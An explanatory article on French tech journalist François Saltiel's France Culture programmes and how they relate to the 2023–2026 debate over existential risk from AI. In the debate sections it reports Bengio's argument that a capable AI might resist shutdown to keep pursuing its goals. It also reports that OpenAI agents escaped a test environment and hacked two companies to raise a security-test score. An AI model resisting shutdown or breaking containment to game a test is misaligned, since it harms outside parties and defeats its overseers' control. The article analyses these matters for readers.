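# François Saltiel, Le Meilleur des mondes and the debate on existential risk from AI

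## François Saltiel and his programme

François Saltiel is a French journalist who writes and broadcasts about digital technology. Since September 2021 he has worked for France Culture, the French public radio station for culture and ideas. He launched a weekly discussion programme there, *Le Meilleur des mondes*, and has a short column in the morning show, *Un monde connecté* ("A connected world"). In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, several well-known AI researchers warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and others of similar standing rejected the idea. The dispute fell within the subject of Saltiel's programme, but his own view of it is hard to establish because on air he mostly interviews other people.

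An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Disinformation, surveillance, lost jobs and biased software can do great harm without coming close to that. A journalist can therefore be gloomy about technology for years without discussing existential risk, so the subtitle of Saltiel's last book before ChatGPT, "selfie of a falling world", does not show that he had taken up the subject.

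### From Arte to France Culture

In its press kit for the 2021–22 season, France Culture (2021) introduced Saltiel as a journalist on *28 minutes*, the evening current-affairs programme of the Franco-German television channel Arte. He was also a producer and taught at the Institut français de presse, the journalism and media school of Panthéon-Assas University in Paris. The short biography does not indicate any background in computer science or AI research.

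He had by then published two books with Flammarion. The first, from 2018, is *Le vendeur de thé qui changea le monde avec un hashtag* ("The tea seller who changed the world with a hashtag"), subtitled as a collection that includes other stories of hashtags "that transform our lives". The second, *La société du sans-contact, selfie d'un monde en chute*, came out in September 2020, during the first year of the Covid pandemic. *Sans contact* is the French term for contactless payment, which Saltiel applied to a whole society.

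Titles are poor evidence for what a book argues, but these two at least show what Saltiel was looking at. In the 2018 title, a hashtag has the power to change the world, apparently a source of some wonder, while in the 2020 title the world is falling. Both concern what phones and platforms do to people who already use them, and neither mentions AI, let alone a machine that escapes human control. The second book's gloom seems to be about ordinary life with digital tools. Someone who comes to the AI debate from that subject may well find extinction a strange place to start, or may find it a natural next worry, and the titles don't show which.

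### A Friday hour about the future

*Le Meilleur des mondes* aired on Fridays from 9 to 10 p.m. France Culture said the programme aimed to "put the future up for debate" and to question the new technologies that are reshaping society. Each week, Saltiel and three guests explored the thin line between fiction and reality, and between utopia and dystopia.

The programme takes its name from the French title of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), which recalls the "best of all possible worlds" that Voltaire mocked in *Candide*. Huxley's World State breeds people in hatcheries for their place in society, conditions them to like it, and gives them a drug called soma to relieve any remaining unhappiness. Humanity is in no danger of dying out, and the book is horrifying because nearly everyone is so comfortable. Some writers on existential risk count a permanent dystopia as a catastrophe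 beyond recovery, so Huxley's world may partly fit the definition, but it is very different from the human extinction that researchers were warning about in 2023. If anything, the programme's name suggests an interest in how technology changes people who go on living.

Sandrine Treiner, who ran the station in 2021, described Saltiel's hour-long programme more plainly in her introduction to the new season. She listed it among the new weekly magazines and said it was about the uses of digital technology. This is narrower than the official aim of putting the future up for debate. A programme on the uses of digital technology would have plenty to discuss in ChatGPT, such as homework, office jobs and fake images, without asking whether AI could end humanity. The official aim, which mentions utopia and dystopia, clearly leaves room for that question.

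At least one admirer heard the programme as being about the present. In January 2023 a listener recommended it on LinuxFr, a French site for users of free software, in a post titled *Un podcast hebdomadaire sur notre dystopie quotidienne* ("A weekly podcast on our everyday dystopia") (vmagnin, 2023). The title is partly a joke, and the post is a single enthusiast's recommendation, but the dystopia it describes is one people already live in. The post appeared two months before the first of the big public warnings about AI.

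At France Culture, the *producteur* of a programme is normally its author as well as its presenter. He chooses the subject, works out the questions with a small team and leads the conversation. The framing of an episode (the choice of question, words, guests and order of speakers) can therefore tell us something about Saltiel, though it also depends on his colleagues and on which guests are available on a Friday night. If a guest calls the fear of extinction absurd, we can conclude only that Saltiel thought the guest worth hearing, not that he agrees.

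With three guests in an hour, each has perhaps fifteen minutes to speak, allowing for the presenter's share. That is generous for broadcasting, and enough to set out an argument and answer an objection. The presenter also has a good deal of influence through the choice of guests, since a panel of three can easily end up two against one, or all on the same side.

From January 2023 listeners could join in on Twitch, a streaming site best known for video games. Satellifacts' *France Culture* (2023), a trade-press notice, reported the station's announcement of 16 January that Saltiel would be live on its Twitch channel every Friday from 8:30 to 11 p.m. France Culture had opened the channel the previous October for a festival called *Et maintenant ?* ("And now?"). Before and after the broadcast, Saltiel would bring his guests into conversation with the site's viewers about "the issues of the future".

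By the time the AI warnings came, the hour of radio was part of two and a half hours of live talk. The other hour and a half matters for working out what Saltiel thinks, because a presenter is more likely to let an opinion slip while chatting with viewers after the show than while keeping three guests to time. It is also the part least likely to survive in the archive. The broadcasts were easier to find, and vmagnin noted that in January 2023 every episode could still be streamed from the programme's page, although downloads went back only two months.

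France Culture, a serious station with a minority audience, had 1.58 million listeners a day in 2020–21, or 2.9% of the population surveyed, and people played its programmes on demand 29 million times a month. In its 2024–25 press kit, France Culture (2024) put the daily figure at nearly 2 million. These numbers cover the entire schedule, so a Friday evening magazine would have had a small part of them.

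### Three minutes alone

For the 2023–24 season, France Culture (2023) described *Un monde connecté* as a daily column in which the producer of *Le Meilleur des mondes* analyses one news item about digital and new technology. Saltiel presents it without guests. It airs at 8:52 a.m., near the end of *Les Matins*, Guillaume Erner's breakfast show on the station. The culture column follows at 8:55, so Saltiel has about three minutes.

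This makes the column better evidence of Saltiel's own views than anything said on the Friday evening programme. When he calls a warning exaggerated or a danger real in the column, and is not quoting someone, the judgement is his. However, the column lasts three minutes, which is enough for a piece of news, some context and a closing remark, but hardly for an argument about whether machines could one day overpower the people who built them. A daily columnist also follows the news, and may sound alarmed one day and amused another without having changed his mind.

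It is unclear whether the column was already running in spring 2023. France Culture listed it that autumn under the heading "new daily appointments", but the same heading covers the whole morning show, which Erner had been presenting for years. The column may have been new, or it may only have been part of a show with a new timetable. In the same season, the scientist and entrepreneur Aurélie Jean also covered algorithms and digital technology at that hour, in a regular 7:56 slot that rotated through the week between her and four other contributors.

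### From technology to the media

*Le Meilleur des mondes* kept its Friday evening hour at 9 p.m. in the 2023–24 season, with a repeat on Saturdays at 10 p.m. It was the last of five weekday magazines in that slot, after those on education, the environment, justice and geography. Emelie de Jong had become the station's director on 15 June 2023, after the main warnings about AI had appeared.

A year later the programme was gone from the printed schedule. For 2024–25 France Culture moved the evening magazines to 8 o'clock and gave Friday to a new programme about life across the country, Nora Hamadi's *Douce France*. A serial drama took the 9 o'clock slot, and the Saturday repeat also disappeared. France Culture gave no reason in the press kit. The change does not necessarily reflect a judgement on Saltiel's work, since the geography programme also lost its evening slot and Saltiel kept his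 morning column.

In 2025 Saltiel again got a weekly hour, on another subject. France Culture (2025) announced his new programme, *La Fabrique de l'information* ("The making of the news"), in its August press kit. It would air on Fridays from 2 to 3 p.m., take listeners behind the scenes of news production, from newsrooms to online content creators, and explain how disinformation works. De Jong wrote in her introduction that it would decode "media narratives". This is the first sign in the station's press kits of the programme's current description.

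The guests and subjects fit the new brief. Radio France's *Baromètre du pluralisme* (2026), a monthly register of everyone invited onto the broadcaster's news and current-affairs programmes, lists four journalists and one academic on *La Fabrique de l'information* on 9 January 2026. Radio France classed the subject under culture and media and under politics. In May, Saltiel devoted programmes to the war of narratives in Lebanon, American late-night shows under Trump and the newsroom of *Le Monde*, according to the episode notes on the *Mécaniques du journalisme* page of Pod Engine, a podcast directory.

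The same directory, Pod Engine, still has a page for the earlier programme, *Le Meilleur des mondes*, with episodes from September 2021 to 30 October 2026. The recent ones are about who decides musical taste, disinformation in the Brazilian elections and a documentary that has caused a stir in Israel. The page describes a programme that analyses the great media narratives and "the way opinion is shaped". The podcast feed probably kept its 2021 name when the newer programme began using it, though France Culture may have revived the name on air in autumn 2026. The station does seem to share episodes between feeds, since the May programmes appeared in the feed of a different series, *Mécaniques du journalisme*.

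*Le Meilleur des mondes* changed its subject between the end of the 2023–24 season and August 2025. It now appears to be a programme about the media, but in spring 2023 its stated subject was still the future and the technologies that might bring it about. The current description is therefore not evidence that Saltiel treated the AI warnings of 2023 as one more media narrative to take apart, though he may have done so.

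Saltiel has continued to cover technology in shorter formats. *Un monde connecté* kept its 8:52 slot in 2025–26, though only from Monday to Thursday, after France Culture gave Fridays to a column on geopolitics. That season the station also made him the digital specialist in *Le Fil Culture G*, a daily series of short audio and video pieces that also has a chef covering gastronomy and an economist covering economics.

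## The warnings of 2023 and the answers to them

The warnings came within about ten weeks, as *Le Meilleur des mondes* was nearing the end of its second season. In late March 2023 a campaign group published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, confirmed that he had left Google. On 30 May he and several hundred others signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction.

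### Two texts and a resignation

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its best language model. The letter asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

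The letter is dated 22 March but made the news a week later. On 29 March Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed that day, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The count has since reached 31,810. Some of the people on the early list denied having signed, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

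The questions in the letter range from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", though the word "extinction" does not appear. The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules under outside audit, and they asked governments for new regulators, liability for harm and ways to label synthetic content. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

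Hinton did not sign. He had worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a vast number of internal connections, and had helped to popularise the standard method for making those adjustments. When he left Google, he was worried about misuse and thought researchers should slow down until they understood the risks better, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023). He denied on Twitter that he had left to criticise the company. Google had "acted very responsibly", he said, and he wanted to speak about the dangers without having to weigh the effect on his employer, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

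The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published the extinction statement. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton, who signed only this text, is listed first, and Bengio, who signed both, is second. Next come Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the laboratories that a pause would have halted. Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner in Grenoble, also signed. Meta's executives did not, and LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, signed neither text.

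The sentence doesn't specify how likely extinction is, how it might happen or what anyone should do about it. CAIS wanted to make the most severe worries easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared them, and a short statement suited that purpose. But because it is so short, we can't infer much from a signature about what the signer believes.

### How people might lose control

Bengio set out much of the reasoning in a May 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. Brains are physical systems, so there is no known reason why a machine could not learn as well as a person does. Such a machine could also read far more than any person, and its copies could pool what each had learned, an advantage Hinton particularly emphasizes. On this view, machines may surpass human ability, perhaps quickly.

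Engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding some results and penalising others, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so it may end up pursuing goals they did not intend. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of money and computing power. A very capable system might therefore resist being shut down, even if nobody built it to do so and it bears people no ill will. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported Bengio's fear that companies racing for dominance could create machines with "preservation goals" of this kind.

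The race matters because it discourages caution. A company that spends an extra year testing its model may lose the market to one that doesn't, and the same holds between countries. The argument therefore applies even to careful engineers, who would have a reason to hurry if they expected a rival to go ahead anyway.

The argument does not give a probability, and it is better at showing that loss of control is possible than at showing how likely it is. Hinton has put the odds of human extinction at 10% to 20%. This is a personal judgement with no record of past cases behind it, though even 10% would be alarming for a risk of extinction.

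### LeCun's answer

LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. His objection rests on a technical claim about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, which LeCun thinks leaves out most of what a person or even an animal knows about the world. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said he would instead build a system with a "world model", which predicts the results of an action and can therefore be used for planning. He regards language models as more or less a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

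Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he explained their success by saying that "language is easy". They pass the bar exam and write code, yet we have no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere. If he is right, the most impressive systems are a poor guide to how close we are to a dangerous one, because their fluent text makes them look more complete than they are.

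LeCun also thinks that engineers can build safe objectives into AI systems. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In their view, evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, and a machine will have no such drive unless somebody puts it there. LeCun proposes that future systems choose their actions by checking them against explicit objectives, including guardrails they cannot override. He expects engineers to improve these over time, as they did with aircraft.

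This reply only partly answers Bengio's argument, which doesn't require an inborn drive. Self-preservation could arise as a means to an ordinary end. Whether guardrails would prevent that depends on whether people can write objectives without loopholes, and on whether the first bad failures are small enough to learn from. Aircraft engineers learned a great deal from crashes, and LeCun expects AI failures to be survivable too because he expects progress to be gradual. In Seoul in October 2026, he said an all-powerful AI could not appear suddenly and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on the Korean site iNews24).

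LeCun is more afraid that a few companies will control AI. He favours open-weight models, which anyone can run or alter because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make the models work. In November 2026 he accused Amodei of talking up the danger for years "so that open models would be made illegal", and compared him to the Ottomans banning the printing press. His post, quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026), responded to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that developers can no longer monitor a model's use or take it back once they release its weights. Anthropic stated that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026).

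Amodei's point about recall is hard to dispute, as is LeCun's argument that rules against open models would favour companies that sell closed ones. Neither man is neutral. Meta published the weights of its Llama models while LeCun worked there, and he now chairs AMI Labs, a company developing an alternative to language models. Their interests are a reason to check their arguments, but don't suggest that either man is insincere.

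### The distraction argument

Other critics objected to the pause letter's subject. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper on the dangers of language models, the first work cited in the letter. In a reply published on 31 March 2023, they argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary "digital minds" while companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's work as training data, spreading synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and concentrating power. In their view, companies choose to do these things and regulators can act against them today, but treating the machine as the agent relieves its builders of responsibility.

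A more suspicious response is that the warnings are good for business. They make the companies' products seem very powerful, and executives who ask for regulation have a fair chance of helping to write it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the May statement, which gave this argument some force. But it cannot explain the warnings from Hinton, who had just left his employer, or Bengio, a university professor.

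In France the philosopher Anne Alombert has argued along related lines in *Schizophrénie numérique* (2023) and *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity", 2025), where her concern is how digital tools affect the mind. In her view, people who let a program write for them may lose practice at expressing themselves, and with it some of their ability to think, while the language around them grows more uniform. She argues that the old fantasy of machines that outthink us hides both this loss and the business interests behind it. Existing machines are enough to cause the damage she describes, so her argument does not depend on whether a superintelligent machine is possible.

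In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, gave the signatories' answer to the distraction argument. He named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks and said that governments and industry must "also" confront the threat to human existence. The pause letter covers both kinds of risk, since it demands liability and watermarking and warns of losing control. The distraction argument is stronger against the extinction statement, which doesn't mention present harms.

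This argument differs from LeCun's, though both lead to impatience with talk of extinction. LeCun argues that dangerous machines are far off and that people can make them safe, while the distraction argument is about where attention goes and who gains from directing it. A person could think extinction a real possibility in fifty years and still want lawmakers to spend this year on biased software. LeCun is also cheerful about much that worries the other critics. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls the idea that AI will eliminate 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid" and AI "just another set of tools". Gebru and her co-authors would be unlikely to describe it that way. He does share their suspicion of motives, and tells people to ignore chief executives who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

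### Who is a "doomer"?

People who reject the warnings often call those who make them "doomers". When a user of the social network Threads asked LeCun whether Amodei was one, he answered, "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'", The Decoder reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine about as capable as a person across most mental work. LeCun saw only two possible explanations, dishonesty or a "huge superiority complex". He left out Anthropic's own reason, which is coherent even if one may find it self-serving. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, cautious developers should be among those at the front.

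The word "doomer" covers people who agree that the risk is real but disagree about how large it is and what to do about it. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, and when Fortune (2026) asked her three years later how likely extinction was, she said "It's not zero" and declined to guess further. Hinton's estimate is high. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that staff there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hendrycks wants a pause in training the most advanced models, according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*. Amodei wants a slower pace but continues to build such models. Bengio is now more hopeful about a technical solution and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on one.

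### The dispute in 2026

In 2023 the heads of the big laboratories signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but not the call for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described how, by July 2026, the campaign for a slowdown had spread from outside critics to the founders of laboratories. On 28 July employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which received 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among the signatories. They expect AI to take over much of AI research, after which it might improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" that development.

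This is less than the pause letter asked for. The signatories want to be able to slow development but disagree on when to do it, as The Decoder pointed out. Their reason, however, resembles the 2023 argument about competition, that no company or country can risk slowing down alone. In September Amodei went further and called on companies to slow down, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Musk agreed.

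LeCun has not changed his position. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that it is "incredibly destructive" to say it might. He still disagrees with Hinton and Bengio largely about how near dangerous systems are and whether engineers can control them.

The evidence has shifted against LeCun on how near superintelligence is. In May 2026 he said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports LeCun's reply that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", an odd sort of superintelligence. The gap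 he points to between language and the physical world is real, but in Seoul he had already exempted mathematics and software from his claim that AI mostly reproduces what people know, and AI would need those skills to speed up AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such acceleration.

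Both sides of the debate about control can point to the same incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI programs that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a security test. LeCun blamed "leaky" test environments and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Better containment might well have stopped them, but they also pursued their assigned goal by means nobody wanted, which is a small-scale version of what Bengio warned of. Bengio doubts that engineering is enough. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands".

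*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examines the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that this risk was low in July 2026, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their judgement supports LeCun about the models of that summer but is much less reassuring about later ones, because the safety they found would shrink as models improve.

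Unlike the other critics, those who speak of distraction argue that warnings of existential risk draw attention away from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reported in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This counts against the simplest form of the distraction argument, but it does not settle whether such warnings affect how parliaments divide their time, funders their money or radio programmes their airtime.

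## How Saltiel and the programme presented the dispute

No broadcast has been found in which Saltiel discusses the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google or the extinction statement, so it is unknown how *Le Meilleur des mondes* presented Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, or whether it mentioned them. An episode on the subject may well exist. Pod Engine lists 82 episodes under the programme's name but shows only the three latest titles, and it charges for its transcripts of 49 episodes. A weekly programme would normally make more than 82 episodes in three seasons, so even the full list probably has gaps.

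The morning column may also have covered the warnings. *Mystical AI, ethical AI?*, the Marseille museum Mucem's announcement of a debate that Saltiel moderated, includes a short biography that dates both the weekly programme and the daily column to September 2021. If that is right, he was on air most mornings in spring 2023 and would have had many chances to mention the warnings. But the biography covers both jobs in one sentence and may have given them the same date by mistake.

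### A debate in Marseille

The museum lists the debate in the fourth season of a series called *Trials of the Century* but gives no date. It must have taken place after March 2023, because the announcement mentions the earlier pause letter. It was probably before autumn 2024, because the biography still refers to *Le Meilleur des mondes* in the present tense.

The announcement begins with the letter, in which "a thousand experts" asked for a pause. "Experts" is a generous term, since the signatories included Elon Musk. The announcement does not mention the letter again, and turns to generative AI, its "vision of the world" and the hopes and fears around it. Mucem asked the panel whether AI can free itself from "existing systems of domination" and serve society and democracy, and how we can build an ethical AI, "as demanded by the Net giants themselves".

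The pause letter expressed the fear that humans might lose control to machines. The museum's first question was about the power some people already have over others, which AI may strengthen or help to change. Both concerns are about power, but resolving one would not resolve the other. A perfectly obedient AI could serve an oppressive government, and an AI built by a democratic public laboratory could still escape its makers' control.

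The remark about the "Net giants" may be ironic, which would bring it close to the suspicion that companies gain from warning about their own products. It could also mean that the demand for ethical AI is now so widespread that even the companies share it. The word "mystical" might refer to the almost religious hopes and fears that people attach to AI, or it may have been partly inspired by one of the guests, the artist Filipe Vilas-Boas, whom the museum pictures in a 2019 performance called *Carrying the cross*.

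Vilas-Boas makes satirical work about the idea of technological progress. The other guest, Charleyne Biondi, has a doctorate in political science and wrote *Dé-coder* (2022), a "counter-history" of digital technology that links technical progress to political crisis. She also followed blockchain regulation for the ratings agency Moody's. Sarah Dietz, who manages the museum's computerised collections, took part as well. They were good choices for a debate about power and progress, but none of them was an AI researcher, so it is unclear who would have explained why a machine might resist being shut down, or why LeCun thinks engineers can prevent it.

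The museum may have written the announcement, and perhaps invited the guests, before Saltiel had any say. The text therefore shows how the event was framed, not what he thought. A moderator can also take a discussion in a different direction from the one announced.

### Two panels at the national library

In February 2025 Saltiel moderated two panels at the Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF) in Paris, as part of the cultural programme of the city's international AI summit. The Ministère de la Culture's *Le Week-end culturel de l'IA à la BnF* gives the date as Saturday 8 February 2024. The year is evidently a misprint, because 8 February fell on a Saturday in 2025 and the page mentions an exhibition due to open in June 2025.

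The morning panel was about how to give artists the freedom to use AI while protecting copyright and keeping information traceable. While the speakers answered questions, screens were to show two AI models' answers to the same questions. Three of the six speakers were the composer Jean-Michel Jarre, the visual artist Justine Emard and the legal scholar Alexandra Bensamoun. The other three headed societies that collect royalties for artists and authors and so have a direct financial interest in copyright.

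The afternoon's subject was news, and the advertised question was how to tell what is true from what is merely plausible when machines generate text from probabilities. Saltiel's guests were the cartoonist Kak, the physicist Étienne Klein, the television fact-checker Julien Pain and Françoise Soulié Fogelman, scientific adviser to the association Hub France IA. Soulié Fogelman might have been able to discuss how far engineers can control advanced systems, but the question did not require it.

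The dangers named in the two descriptions concern artists' rights and false information, not extinction or loss of control. This is unsurprising for a family event where children aged six to ten could make playing cards of Greek heroes with generative AI. The Ministère de la Culture and its partners presumably set the subjects. Their choice of Saltiel as chair suggests that they thought he was a good person to lead a discussion of AI's effects on culture and the media. That is some evidence of his reputation but very little evidence of his beliefs.

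France Culture did cover more powerful AI that same week. SCAI's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre, announced a discussion called "From Weak AI to Strong AI: Paranoia", about whether people who talk about AI that could surpass humans agree on what they mean. The guests were the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, the ethicist Giada Pistilli and the engineer Axel Cypel. SCAI names neither the programme nor the presenter, and *Le Meilleur des mondes* was not in that season's schedule, so there is no basis for crediting the podcast to Saltiel.

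### The vacuum cleaner

Alexandra Klinnik interviews Saltiel in Bremme's *Bienvenue en post-réalité* (2025), an issue of *Méta-Media*, the France Télévisions magazine on media trends. She starts with his 2020 book about the contactless society and mostly asks about screens and human relationships.

His main complaint is that screens now stand between people, and that companies make money from things people used to do directly. Drawing on the American scholar Sherry Turkle, he argues that we ask more of technology because we expect less of one another. He gives voice messages as an example. The sender can talk for several minutes without interruption and the recipient has time to prepare an answer, so neither risks a real conversation, in which the other person might say something unexpected. Even on a video call, he adds, two people who seem to be looking each other in the eye are looking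 at a camera.

Chatbots take this simulation further. Saltiel thinks they only simulate language, thought and understanding, and that someone who confides in one is not having an exchange. He compares it to talking to a vacuum cleaner ("On parle à un aspirateur") that seems intelligent but is as stupid as any other.

This is the closest he comes to the dispute of 2023. His point somewhat resembles LeCun's warning about fluent language, but LeCun is talking about what the machines can do, and Saltiel mainly about whether there is anyone there to talk to. The argument for existential risk doesn't require anyone to be there, so a reader can agree with Saltiel about friendship and also with Bengio about danger. A system that plans well enough could pursue a harmful goal without understanding anything as a person does, much as a chess program can win without knowing what a game is.

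If Saltiel also meant the comparison as a judgement of ability, he would have had little reason to fear losing control of such machines. Such a judgement now looks wrong, given what AI has since done in mathematics, though the comparison may still be right as a remark about company.

Klinnik also mentions one of Saltiel's *Un monde connecté* columns, about Mark Zuckerberg's plan to make chatbots our new friends. It is a rare example of what Saltiel said about AI on air. He tells her that Zuckerberg, through Facebook, helped damage real relationships and now wants to sell a remedy for the resulting loneliness. Saltiel considers this typical of new technology, whose makers create a problem, offer the solution and profit from both.

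Saltiel doesn't expect the big American platforms to reform, because their business depends on holding people's attention. He says people can learn to ask why they opened an app before they scroll for three hours, but he also wants Europe to act against addictive features and "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. When he talks about guardrails, he means ethical and legal limits on companies, whereas LeCun means objectives inside the machine. He hopes European firms can turn such limits into a competitive advantage by offering platforms that protect users' mental health.

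He is lukewarm about bans. He says they at least send a message that people have had enough, but he would rather develop attractive alternatives, and he points out that teenagers also find help and community on social networks. He is talking about the platforms people use every day, so we can't infer from this whether he would have supported a six-month pause in training the largest AI models.

In the interview, Saltiel also describes *Le Meilleur des mondes*, which, according to an editor's note, is no longer running. He thinks the general media struggle with digital technology because it is technical and brings a new revolution or trend "every three days". He had tried to treat it as a subject in its own right, asking, for example, what an algorithm is and who designs one. This is closer to the station director's description of a programme about the uses of digital technology than to the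 programme's official aim of debating the future. Asking who designs an algorithm also directs attention to the people responsible for it, as Gebru and her co-authors wanted the AI debate to do.

When Klinnik asks whether he is optimistic about the future, Saltiel says he is by nature, and points to the success of music festivals and people's wish to be together. The question was broad enough for him to mention any fear he had, but he does not mention extinction or loss of control over AI there or elsewhere in the interview. Since the conversation was about human relationships, the omission is weak evidence of what he thought about either.

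### Four possible positions

Little evidence suggests that Saltiel took existential risk seriously. His programme promised to explore dystopias, and the Marseille debate started from a letter that warns of losing control of civilisation, but there is no statement from him that the danger is real. His cheerfulness in 2025 is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will probably kill everyone, though it would be compatible with belief in a smaller risk. Someone who accepted Hinton's estimate could be optimistic on balance and still think the danger enormous.

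It is easier to imagine Saltiel making the distraction argument. He distrusts technology companies, worries about harm they already do and thinks chatbots are much less intelligent than they seem. His complaint about Zuckerberg could also apply to Altman, who builds powerful AI and warns of its dangers. But Saltiel doesn't make that connection in the interview, or discuss the warnings that the distraction argument is about. His call for stronger rules would also fit well with the pause letter.

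Saltiel may instead have treated the warnings as one story about technology among many. This would fit the range of his work, from hashtags to artificial friends, and the Marseille announcement, where the pause letter mainly introduces a wider debate. His remark about a revolution every three days suggests some weariness with technological excitement. But the museum and the ministry probably chose the subjects of the public debates, so those events are poor evidence of his priorities. The broadcasts of spring 2023 would be much better evidence, because several Fridays spent on the warnings would show that he considered them more than another item of digital news.

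Saltiel has no known public position. He may never have taken one, which would be normal for a presenter whose job was to question three guests. But very little of what he said is accessible, and a single sentence on air could show that he did. His column was broadcast every weekday, roughly 200 times a season, and the instalment about Zuckerberg is only one of these. There were also conversations with viewers on Twitch before and after the Friday programme.
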